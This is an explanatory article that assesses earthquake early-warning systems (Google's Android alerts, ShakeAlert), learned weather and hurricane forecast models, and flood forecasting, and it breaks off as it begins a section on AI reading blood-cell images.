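Android Earthquake Alerts collects signals only from phones that are charging and stationary when they start to shake. A slammed door might also shake a phone, so the server compares the times and places of many signals with the pattern that an earthquake at each possible location would produce. The system declares an earthquake when the signals fit one of these patterns well enough. It estimates the magnitude from the arrival times and strength of the P-waves and S-waves, as Google's Marc Stogaitis explained to Physics World.

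Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, but what matters to a person is intensity, or how strongly the ground shakes where they are. Seismologists grade intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale. The system predicts intensity across the region and sends alerts only if the estimated magnitude is above about 4.5. "Be Aware" alerts go to places with a predicted intensity of 3 or 4, and "Take Action" alerts go to places with 5 or more. The server repeats the estimate every second as data arrives from more phones, and it widens the alert areas if the magnitude rises enough.

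Google has since added a middle level, "Be Ready", which its *Android Early Earthquake Warnings* lists with the other two. The earthquakes in Türkiye described below happened before this change. In October 2026 Google was expanding the service from 98 to more than 200 regions, according to Slashdot's *Google Updates Android Earthquake Alerts With 200+ Regions* (2026).

Phones are poor seismometers, but there are many of them. Mousavi and colleagues counted 560 phones that responded to the Marmara earthquake within 30 kilometres of the epicentre (the point on the surface above the source), where the national network had two stations. They warn that phones are unlikely to outperform a good station network where few people live.

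False alerts seem to be rare. Google's researchers reported alerts for 1,279 events over three years, of which three were false, with thunderstorms among the causes. These figures come from a news report in the journal *Science*, reprinted in UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*. But an alert for a real earthquake isn't counted as false even if the system gets the size badly wrong, as it did in Türkiye in 2023.

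### ShakeAlert's stations

In California, Oregon and Washington, Google passes on warnings from ShakeAlert, which the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) runs. ShakeAlert relies on seismometers at fixed stations. Carrier Management (2024) reported that ShakeAlert's operators expected to have more than 2,000 stations by the end of 2025. The warnings can also trigger machinery directly, for example to slow trains or open firehouse doors before they jam.

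Three algorithms analyse the data at the same time, according to ShakeAlert. The first, EPIC, compares the average ground motion over a short recent period with the average over a longer one. If the ratio exceeds a set value, the station triggers. EPIC then searches a grid of possible locations for the one that best fits the triggers, according to a paper on the system by Given. It estimates magnitude from the largest ground displacement in the P-wave, using a formula based on past earthquakes, according to the Southern California Seismic Network. EPIC is usually the quickest of the three, but it treats the earthquake as a single point.

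A large earthquake breaks a long stretch of fault, so the second algorithm, FinDer, matches the pattern of shaking against precalculated templates to estimate the fault's length and direction. The third, GFAST, uses satellite positioning receivers to measure how far the ground has moved, which is often many metres in the largest earthquakes, according to Alaska Native News' *New funding advances earthquake early warning for Alaska*. ShakeAlert then combines the estimates, predicts the shaking and publishes a message if the result passes its thresholds.

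The services that deliver these messages set their own thresholds. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* says the MyShake app alerts people to earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 if they are expected to feel at least weak shaking, while text-style Wireless Emergency Alerts require at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking. After a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County in June 2026, people as far away as Modesto received alerts. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told CBS News that MyShake's low threshold was probably the reason (*Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*).

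### Where neural networks help

These warnings are "AI" only in a loose sense. Most of the steps described so far are hand-written rules, though some formulas use numbers that seismologists fitted to past earthquakes. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* reports that Google's system also relies on classic signal-processing rules. It adds that the company is introducing unspecified AI forecasting models.

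Learned models have made more progress at picking, which is marking the moment a wave reaches a sensor. *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025) shows how such a model works. For every moment in a recording, the model gives a probability that a P-wave is arriving. Wherever the probability stays above a threshold, the software marks the moment when the probability peaks as the arrival, or "pick". The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced finding real arrivals with ignoring noise.

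One neural picker already runs in real time in Southern California, using measurements from a fibre-optic cable that acts as a long line of sensors. *Real-time processing of distributed acoustic sensing data for earthquake monitoring operations* (2025) reports that it detected more than 400 aftershocks from about 150 kilometres away after a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in August 2024. Lowering the trigger ratio in the older method would also have caught more weak aftershocks, but with many more false picks from traffic and instrument noise. The neural picker improves earthquake monitoring, but this result doesn't show that the public would get faster or more accurate alerts, since dangerous earthquakes are rarely too faint for the older method to detect.

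Even with better picks, software must also decide which ones belong to the same earthquake. *QuakeConsensus* (2026) points out that grouping software can build an event out of picks that belong to no earthquake. It proposes keeping an event only if at least two grouping programs find it. Accepting events that any one program finds would recover more missed earthquakes but also let in every program's false ones.

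### Türkiye, February 2023

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each full step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts. It also sent half a million "Be Aware" alerts, but these did not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, so they would not have woken many people. For a second large earthquake later that day, the system sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and just under 4 million "Be Aware" alerts.

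In figures published only in 2025, Google's researchers traced the failure to several weaknesses. According to a passage from their *Science* paper that a reader quoted on Hacker News, the system stopped updating its estimate 10 seconds after first detecting the earthquake, which had started slowly. Many of the phones also triggered late and were noisy, meaning that they picked up a lot of movement unrelated to earthquakes. In addition, phones that received a "Be Aware" alert vibrated, which stopped them from detecting the ground's motion.

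Google's engineers had set the 10-second limit because they worried that later updates might bring in stray data and trigger an alert over far too large an area. They now allow updates for 30 seconds and check how quickly the estimates change. They also select phones more carefully, and alerts no longer make the detecting phones vibrate.

The simulation mentioned in the first section used this revised algorithm. It produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. So the phones had recorded enough data for a much better warning, although the engineers had studied this earthquake before revising the algorithm.

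In *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) found that Earthquake Network, a phone network based on an app that people install voluntarily, gave some places up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking during one earthquake.

It is hard to say how many lives better alerts would have saved. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes, many of them asleep in buildings that collapsed. Thirty-five seconds might be enough to leave a ground-floor flat, but not one on a high floor. Ebru Bozdağ, a seismologist quoted by UNDEF, said most of the risk comes from unreinforced buildings, which alerts cannot make safer.

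#### Why the largest earthquakes are the hardest

A large earthquake takes time to grow. The break starts at one point and spreads along the fault, typically at 2 to 3 kilometres per second. At 3 kilometres per second, it would cross 15 kilometres of fault in 5 seconds but would need 100 seconds to cross 300 kilometres. After 5 seconds, the longer break still has most of its growth ahead, but the early data may look much like those from the shorter one. An estimate of the earthquake's size at that moment could be reasonable for the break so far but far too low for its final size.

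Methods based on the first P-waves also saturate, meaning that above a certain size, their magnitude estimates stop rising in step with the real magnitude. ShakeAlert's satellite receivers and fault templates are meant to deal with this. Very large earthquakes are also rare, which leaves little data for tuning or testing any method.

According to Stogaitis, Google says the median error of its first magnitude estimates fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. That is a clear improvement for the typical earthquake, but small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so the median could fall even if the system still underestimated the rare, very large ones.

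Google's system faced a harder test in June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela in quick succession. The country has no national warning system, but some people there received Google's alerts before the shaking, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026). Screenshots described in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) showed an estimated magnitude of 6.2. If the estimate never rose much above that, the system was still underestimating very large earthquakes by a full unit or more. But the system may have raised the estimate after the screenshots were taken.

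### Marmara, April 2025

The magnitude 6.2 Marmara earthquake was closer to the size the system handles well. Mousavi and colleagues call that size a "sweet spot" because it is large enough to justify alerts over a wide area but small enough to avoid saturation. Their data show how the estimate grew and how far each alert area reached from the epicentre.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | "Be Aware" reach | "Take Action" reach |
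|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | None |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km |
| 10.9 | 5.58 | 234 km | 14 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km |

The lower-level alert did well, covering 90% of the people who should have received it, with 99% precision and a median warning of 56 seconds. That 90% was about 36 million residents of areas the system alerted in time, whether or not they had an Android phone that was switched on and online. About 16 million users actually got an alert. The long warnings went mainly to distant places with weak shaking. Istanbul, about 75 kilometres from the epicentre, had roughly 5 seconds.

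The "Take Action" alert failed almost completely. It could have reached only about 1% of the roughly 8 million people exposed to moderate shaking, and it would have arrived too late. The epicentre was at sea, so much of the small "Take Action" area was water.

The final magnitude estimate was only about 0.2 too low, which may not fully explain the failure. When the estimate rose by a similar amount between the last two rows of the table, the "Take Action" area grew by only about a kilometre, although the estimated depth also changed. The formulas that turn magnitude into expected shaking may explain some of the gap. Soft ground also strengthened the shaking in some places.

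The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., when most people could notice an ordinary notification. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that "Be Aware" alerts would largely have failed to wake people at night, so a similar earthquake twelve hours later could have left most of those 8 million people without a useful warning.

The system also handled aftershocks poorly. About two minutes after the main earthquake, it detected one and estimated its magnitude at 4.13, too small for an alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Fewer phones may have been still enough to measure it because people had picked theirs up after the first alert. Later, a magnitude 5.0 aftershock followed a smaller one so closely that the system didn't recognise it as a separate event.

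Everyone who wrote this evaluation lists a Google affiliation, and Google paid for the work. They checked the alerts against outside shaking maps and reported the "Take Action" failure plainly. But the phone data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis. Google's accounts also differ. In July 2025, Stogaitis wrote that the first alert came after 8.0 seconds and that over 11 million alerts went out, while the later paper gives less than 6 seconds and 16 million users.

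#### What users reported

Each alert came with a short survey, and 67,056 people answered the question about timing. About half (50.5%) said the alert came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% afterwards. The calculated figures, however, include very few late alerts. Mousavi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people's uncertain memory of a frightening moment, though they can't rule out delays on some phones. Most respondents within 50 kilometres of the epicentre said the alert came during or after the shaking, which fits the simple warning-time calculation above.

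Half is still better than the system's usual record. Stogaitis and colleagues found that 36% of people who gave feedback across the countries the system served had received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

About 92% of the Marmara respondents called the alert somewhat or extremely useful. Excluding people who answered "none of the above", 25.4% said they next shared the alert with others, 20.9% dropped to the ground, took cover and held on, and 17.7% did nothing. The paper combines the first two groups into an "active response" of 46.4%, but only the second group acted to protect themselves.

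The respondents chose to take part and made up only about 4 in every 1,000 alerted users. People who found the alert helpful may have been more willing to answer, while anyone who was hurt or had fled without a phone was less likely to. The answers can suggest how people react to alerts, but not what share of the public took cover. They also can't show whether the alerts reduced or added to panic, which was the cause of most of the at least 359 injuries in Istanbul, according to early reports.

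### Nevada, December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People across Northern California received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on, and at least one television station reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. The USGS quickly cancelled the warning.

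*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) traces the false alert to misleading signals from five stations, not to ground movement at several stations, as officials first thought. Three stations sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a town or city, picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's software treated all five signals as one earthquake, and its checks against such signals didn't prevent the alert.

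Requiring several stations to agree gives much less protection when some of them share a technical fault, as three did here. ShakeAlert's design includes duplicate processing in separate data centres, as USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* explains, but this wouldn't have helped much either, because two working computers that receive the same false readings can reach the same wrong answer.

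De Groot told KQED that this was the first alert ShakeAlert had delivered for an earthquake that didn't happen, though it had sometimes alerted too many people for real ones. MyShake said it had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One complete false alarm is a good record, and officials reported no injuries from it. Google has had false alarms too, and apologised for one in Brazil in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans’ Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes*.

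### How long to wait

ShakeAlert could require more stations or a few more seconds of data before it sends an alert. That might have stopped the Nevada alert, but it would also delay the warning in every real earthquake, and the delay would matter most to people near the source. The USGS says it is changing how the software handles false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

Sending a limited alert early and widening it as more data arrive partly avoids the choice between speed and accuracy. According to *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities*, the current version of ShakeAlert alerts only people within 100 kilometres of the epicentre for the first five seconds after detection. People farther away have time to spare, so they can wait for a better estimate. Google's longer updating period similarly lets the estimate grow without delaying the first alert.

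This helps much more with the size of a real earthquake than with a false alarm, because an alarm can't be undone once a phone has sounded it. It also does little for people close to the source. If every alert in the Marmara earthquake had gone out four seconds later, Istanbul's warning would have shrunk from about 5 seconds to about 1.

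## How far can AI forecasts of storms and floods be trusted?

Storm forecasters have days to compare several models and correct earlier errors, whereas an earthquake warning system has seconds. But evacuating a coast also takes days, so officials often have to act on a forecast for three to five days ahead, when the errors are largest.

Until recently, storm and flood forecasts came mainly from physical models. A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each box a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity based on recent observations. It then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day the forecaster wants. A full forecast takes hours on a supercomputer.

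### How a learned weather model works

A learned weather model doesn't solve those equations. Its developers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather, and the network learns to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into its state some hours later. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the step roughly like this:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

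Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere, N is the network and Δt is the time step, usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds the network's output back in as its next input. With six-hour steps, a 15-day forecast takes 60 runs of the network.

AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by combining old observations with a physical model. The physical model fills gaps in the observations, such as winds over parts of the ocean that nobody measured in 1985. AI models therefore depend on physical models for their training data, and usually for the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts. But they need far less computing to produce a forecast. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on an AI chip, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's account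 of its own model.

That speed makes large ensemble forecasts practical. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same event, run with small differences to show the range of possible outcomes. DeepMind's design combines four separately trained networks and adds learned variations within each, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues explain in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). The system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. If an outcome has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), while an ensemble of 1,000 should include it about ten times. The larger ensemble helps only if the model gives the outcome the right probability, because a model that makes all storms too weak will repeat that error in all 1,000 forecasts.

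#### Why a blurred forecast can score well

AI models often forecast storms that are too weak, partly because of how developers penalise errors in training. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 knots (185 kilometres an hour) to one of two neighbouring towns and 40 knots to the other, and the data don't reveal which is which. Guessing gives a perfect forecast half the time and a total squared error of 60² + 60² = 7,200 the other half, for an average of 3,600. Forecasting 70 knots for both towns always gives an error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. A model trained to reduce squared error will therefore learn to forecast 70 knots for both, even though neither town will get winds of that speed.

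Many early learned models used this kind of penalty. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison project backed by the World Meteorological Organization, points out that the penalty also gives these models an advantage, possibly a superficial one, when evaluators score forecasts by squared error.

DeepMind uses a penalty called the continuous ranked probability score, and in training it compares two ensemble members at a time, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for its paper in *Nature*. The penalty is the average distance of the two members from the truth, minus half the distance between them. For either town in the example, two members drawn at random from 100 and 40 knots get an average penalty of 30 − 15 = 15. Two members that both predict 70 get 30, so blurring the forecast no longer lowers the penalty.

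A better training penalty can't correct errors in the training data, and the standard reanalysis underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. DeepMind therefore also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 historical storms, so that it predicts each storm's maximum wind directly, as well as the weather on its 28-kilometre grid.

#### Accurate without behaving like the atmosphere

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one network to forecast the weather and an identical one to run it backwards, and found odd signs of what such networks learn. The forecasts remained useful for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5 days. Physical equations can't produce useful backcasts, because small errors grow uncontrollably when a computer runs the equations in reverse. The learned models also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny initial differences grow very quickly.

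The researchers trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions, and they think the same omission helps to explain why the forecasts are so good. When they ran one model, Pangu-Weather, in steps of one hour instead of 24, tiny differences grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. So experts have to judge these models by comparing their forecasts with what happened, not by whether they seem to follow the physics.

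### The 2025 hurricane season

After each season, staff at the US National Hurricane Center reconstruct where every storm went and how strong it was, then measure how far off each forecast was. They compare models only on the same set of forecasts. Some models finish too late for the forecasters' deadline, so the center uses an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles, converted here to kilometres. The "official" forecast is the one the center's human forecasters issue.

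| Hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | European physical model | American physical model | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58 km | 49 km | 70 km | 85 km | 170 |
| 48 | 91 km | 77 km | 121 km | 146 km | 135 |
| 72 | 151 km | 123 km | 190 km | 238 km | 103 |
| 96 | 211 km | 207 km | 234 km | 410 km | 78 |
| 120 | 312 km | 321 km | 323 km | 671 km | 59 |

DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts from 24 to 72 hours ahead, a bigger difference than the report's word "slightly" suggests. That advantage was gone by five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind and the human forecasters were about level for the first day and a half, but DeepMind's errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

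The next table gives the average errors, in knots, in forecasts of maximum wind for Atlantic storms. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and records of past storms.

| Hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | European physical model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
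| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

On wind, DeepMind's model only matched the forecasters in the Atlantic and did worse than them in the eastern Pacific. That is still surprising for a model with such a coarse grid, because meteorologists had long thought that good wind forecasts needed a very fine one.

One season is a small sample. The center issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts come from a handful of storms and largely cover the same weather. Google also changed the system during the season, updating its storm-tracking software in September 2025 and putting a newer version of the model into operation in October. The official forecasts weren't independent of DeepMind's, because the forecasters could look at its output before issuing their own.

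Cangialosi and Martinez, who assessed the forecasts, also co-wrote DeepMind's own paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), as did several of their colleagues. This could bias their assessment, but a track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, which leaves little room for favourable judgement.

#### Hurricane Melissa

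Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for a landfall. It killed 45 people there, by the center's preliminary count. Model forecasts of its path varied widely because the winds steering it were weak. The American physical model wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching the island.

The official forecast for Melissa did very well. In Reinhart, *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a senior forecaster at the center reports that the track forecast made four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 kilometres). Five days ahead, when Melissa was still a 40-knot storm, the center predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica. That was 35 knots too low, but already enough to warn of a disaster. Jamaicans had nearly three days' notice that the storm would hit at Category 5,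 the highest category.

Google DeepMind says its model helped the center make this forecast by predicting the storm's rapid strengthening. It probably did, particularly on the track, where Reinhart ranks it level with the official forecast or slightly better. But the official wind forecast had smaller errors than every model up to 96 hours ahead, so the forecasters must have added something beyond what the models provided.

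#### An extra day of warning?

DeepMind's main claim is that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company based this on storms from 2023 and 2024, but the center's 2025 figures allow a rough check. DeepMind's average three-day track error in the Atlantic was 123 kilometres, almost the same as the European physical model's two-day error of 121, which is consistent with the claim. The gain over the official forecast was much smaller, at about nine hours. The official error reached 123 kilometres about 63 hours ahead, assuming it grew steadily between the published points, compared with 72 hours for DeepMind.

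DeepMind scored forecasts only when all the models predicted a storm and the storm existed. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that this favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and asked for hit rates as well. The center's track and wind tables have a similar gap, because they leave out storms that a model predicted but that never formed. The same referee found little evidence for the model's forecasts beyond five days, though DeepMind advertised it as forecasting up to 15. However, the referee also tested the live forecasts independently and found that they predicted intensity better than existing models did.

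Forecasts of whether a storm will form need to be tested separately. A study led by the University of Miami (2026) compared these forecasts from the European Centre's learned and physical models for the Atlantic. It suggests that the learned model can give useful guidance several days before a storm develops.

### Good tracks and weak winds

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the European physical model in the tables above, and it also runs a learned model called AIFS. In 2025 AIFS beat the official track forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific but had no skill at all on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). "Skill" has an exact meaning here:

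Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the wind table, DeepMind's model had a skill of 46% at 48 hours, and the European physical model had −6%. A negative value means that the simple baseline was more accurate. So poor wind forecasts are a general weakness of coarse global models, which DeepMind seems to have avoided by training on recorded storm strengths.

*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS's wind forecasts in 2025 were almost 29 knots too low on average. AIFS's training makes this worse. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that training a model on several forecast steps in a row greatly improved its storm tracks but left the storms far too weak. The blurring in the two-town example probably explains this, since a storm's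 exact position is harder to predict several steps ahead and blurring therefore reduces the model's error more.

Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second model to predict AIFS's error from the storm's forecast track, its strength and the air around it. The training data covered storms from 2016 to 2024, and the test used storms from 2025. The correction cut the average bias from −29 knots to about −2. That figure makes the corrected forecasts look a little more accurate than they are, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low. The average size of the error, about 11 knots, is a better measure of accuracy, and it matches DeepMind's.

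For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the correction reduced the error from about 70 knots to 23. These are the developers' own results on past storms. The correction is a prototype for AIFS's single forecast, but forecasters mostly rely on the ensemble. Researchers at Alibaba and the Zhejiang Meteorological Observatory are also trying to correct such biases (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction*, 2026).

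Outside the tropics, too, learned models forecast a storm's track better than its strength. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) followed more than 1,000 winter storms in seven learned models. The models forecast the storms' tracks about as accurately as the European physical model for up to ten days, but their errors in intensity persisted.

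### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but both were less accurate than those of HCCA, a blend of several models that the center corrects for their past errors. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, supplied these figures, and he too is an author of DeepMind's paper.

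The Atlantic contributed little to this record. It had only one hurricane all season, while the eastern and central Pacific together had their most active season ever, as WFTV reported in *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). The Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, hit Florida on 9 October. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the AI models did "quite well" on its track. A week before Isaias formed, DeepMind's model had indicated that a storm could develop.

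Someone planning an evacuation needs a forecast that is steady as well as accurate on average. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had smaller track errors than any other model or the official forecast. But its predicted track jumped around from run to run, while the human forecasters moved theirs steadily east. Franklin thought the human forecasters settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager who ordered an evacuation on one run and cancelled it on the next would soon lose the public's trust, so the center gives up a little accuracy to avoid such swings.

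Even a record-breaking forecast leaves much doubt about where a storm will go. The National Hurricane Center sizes the circles that form its forecast cone so that two-thirds of its recent errors fall inside them. For 2026, the five-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), and the storm's center will be outside it about one time in three.

### The dispute over extremes

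A model that forecasts well on average may still fail in the rarest weather, where failures do the most harm. Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data to test whether it could extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physical models still forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models do. Chalumeau and colleagues cite both studies as reasons to worry that learned models succeed only in conditions that their training data cover well, which is an example of the problem of distribution shift.

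Chalumeau and colleagues then ran their own test, comparing two DeepMind models with the European Centre's physical ensemble on storms from 2025. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA, which has an interest in storm losses but isn't selling a weather model. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map, then scored the map by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual location. Of 53 storms, 41 had enough data to score. The newer DeepMind model beat the physical ensemble on about 90% of these, and the older one, GenCast, beat it on 78%.

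This score counts only the ensemble members that contain the storm, so it could favour a model that predicts the storm in fewer members, as *Nature*'s referee feared. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the newer DeepMind model had the storm in 79% of its members on average, against 66% for the physical ensemble.

Both learned models underestimated the peak winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The learned models predicted where the wind would be strongest better than how strong it would be. Their ensembles also estimated the forecast's uncertainty poorly.

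#### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can easily be excellent at forecasting a storm's track and poor at forecasting its peak wind. The track depends mostly on air currents hundreds or thousands of kilometres across, and 40 years of data contain many examples of those. Peak wind depends on a small core that the model's grid barely resolves.

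An extreme storm can still resemble storms in a model's training data. Melissa was among the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, but DeepMind had trained its model on nearly 5,000 storms, including earlier ones of Category 5. Sun and colleagues removed such storms from the training data to test what happens when a storm exceeds anything in that data. The DeepMind model's success with Melissa doesn't answer that question. The record-breaking events that Zhang and colleagues studied come closer to that situation.

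DeepMind's model matched the human forecasters on wind in the center's tables, but Chalumeau and colleagues found its winds too weak, probably because the two evaluations measured different outputs. DeepMind used storm records to train the model to predict each storm's maximum wind as a separate number, and the center scored that number. Chalumeau and colleagues used the highest wind on the model's grid. Anyone using these forecasts needs to know which of the two figures they are looking at.

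The studies also tested different kinds of model. Chalumeau and colleagues note that much of the earlier evidence came from single-forecast models, which are the most prone to blurring. Newer ensembles may do better on record-breaking weather too, but accurate track forecasts for 41 storms in one year aren't enough to show that.

For now, the evidence supports relying heavily on the best learned models to forecast a storm's track up to five days ahead. It supports much less confidence in their forecasts of peak winds, unless someone has trained or corrected the model for that purpose, and less still in their forecasts of unprecedented weather. Weather services still need physical models to check the learned ones and to supply the quantities that learned models don't produce. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe hybrids in which a learned model's large-scale forecast steers a physical model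 that fills in the local detail. These hybrids combine the better tracks with more realistic extremes.

### From rain to river levels

A good hurricane track is only part of a flood forecast. Tropical Storm Barry in 2025 never became a hurricane, but its flooding and rough surf killed eight people in Mexico, by Reinhart's count. One of the *Nature* referees noted that DeepMind's paper mentioned rainfall only briefly.

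To forecast a river flood, a model has to estimate how much rain will fall, how much of it the ground will absorb and how quickly the rest will reach the river. Hydrologists traditionally tune a separate model to each river, using years of gauge readings. Many rivers, especially in poorer countries, have no gauge, so there are no readings to tune a model with.

Learned river models get around this by training on data from thousands of gauged rivers at once. For each river, the network receives past and forecast weather, along with features of the land that drains into it, such as area, slope and soil. It also keeps a running memory of earlier conditions, because heavy rain on soaked ground causes a bigger flood than the same rain after a drought. If the network learns how steep, clay-covered valleys generally respond to rain, it can make a forecast for such a valley even if nobody has measured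 its river.

Google's Flood Hub, a public website, uses a model of this type. Google's own researchers reported in 2024 that its five-day forecasts of extreme floods on ungauged rivers were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the European Union's global flood system. They could check this only on rivers that have gauges, by withholding those gauges' records from the model during training. Rivers that have never had a gauge may differ in ways that affect the forecasts, for example because an unrecorded dam controls the flow.

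Flash floods are much harder to forecast. A small valley can flood within an hour or two of a cloudburst, and the cloudburst may be smaller than one square of a global model's grid. If 100 millimetres of rain falls on 50 square kilometres, the average over a grid square 28 kilometres wide (784 square kilometres) is about 6 millimetres, which looks like an ordinary wet day. Small streams also have few gauges, so there are fewer examples for training models. Radar and local rain gauges help, but they often give people minutes of warning rather than days.

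#### Paying people before the flood

On large rivers, where water takes days to travel downstream, aid agencies can use a forecast to send people money before the flood arrives. Families can then buy food, move their animals or pay for transport while the roads are still open. The agency chooses the trigger for payment in advance, such as a 50% chance that the river will pass a certain level, so that nobody has to debate when to pay as the flood approaches.

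The rule from the first section for choosing a threshold applies here too. Suppose that an unnecessary payment wastes $20 of value per family, and that a flood without a payment causes each family $80 in losses that the money would have prevented. The agency should then pay whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. These numbers are invented, but a false alarm does less harm when it leads to a payment than when it leads to an evacuation, because a poor family can still use the money if no flood comes. An agency can therefore sensibly make payments based on forecasts that are too uncertain to justify evacuating a town.

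In July 2020 the World Food Programme paid families along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before the flood reached its peak. It relied on conventional forecasts, so its experience supports paying early but is little evidence of how well a machine-learning model would time the payments. On a river without a gauge, the agency would need satellite images or reports from residents to check whether the forecast had been right.

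## How does AI read blood-cell images?

A laboratory can keep a blood smear and re-examine it, but someone has to suspect an error first. There may be only a handful of abnormal cells among thousands, and they can look much like healthy ones.

### What a smear can reveal

Most blood samples first go through an automated counter, which counts the red cells, white cells and platelets (small fragments that help blood clot). Counters are poor at judging what cells look like. *Evaluation of Scopio Labs X100 Full Field PBS* explains that each laboratory therefore has its own rules for when a counter's result should lead to a smear.

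The most urgent finding is often a blast, an immature cell that normally stays in the bone marrow. Blasts in the blood can be the first sign of leukaemia. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages of AI-based whole blood film scanning for blast detection*, examined 157 samples with very low white-cell counts and found blasts in 17. Some of the patients with blasts had come to hospital with a fever, a cough or mouth ulcers, and not all of them were on a cancer or blood ward. The hospital's counter had flagged 45 samples for possible blasts, but only 8 of those contained any, and it missed the other 9 samples that did.

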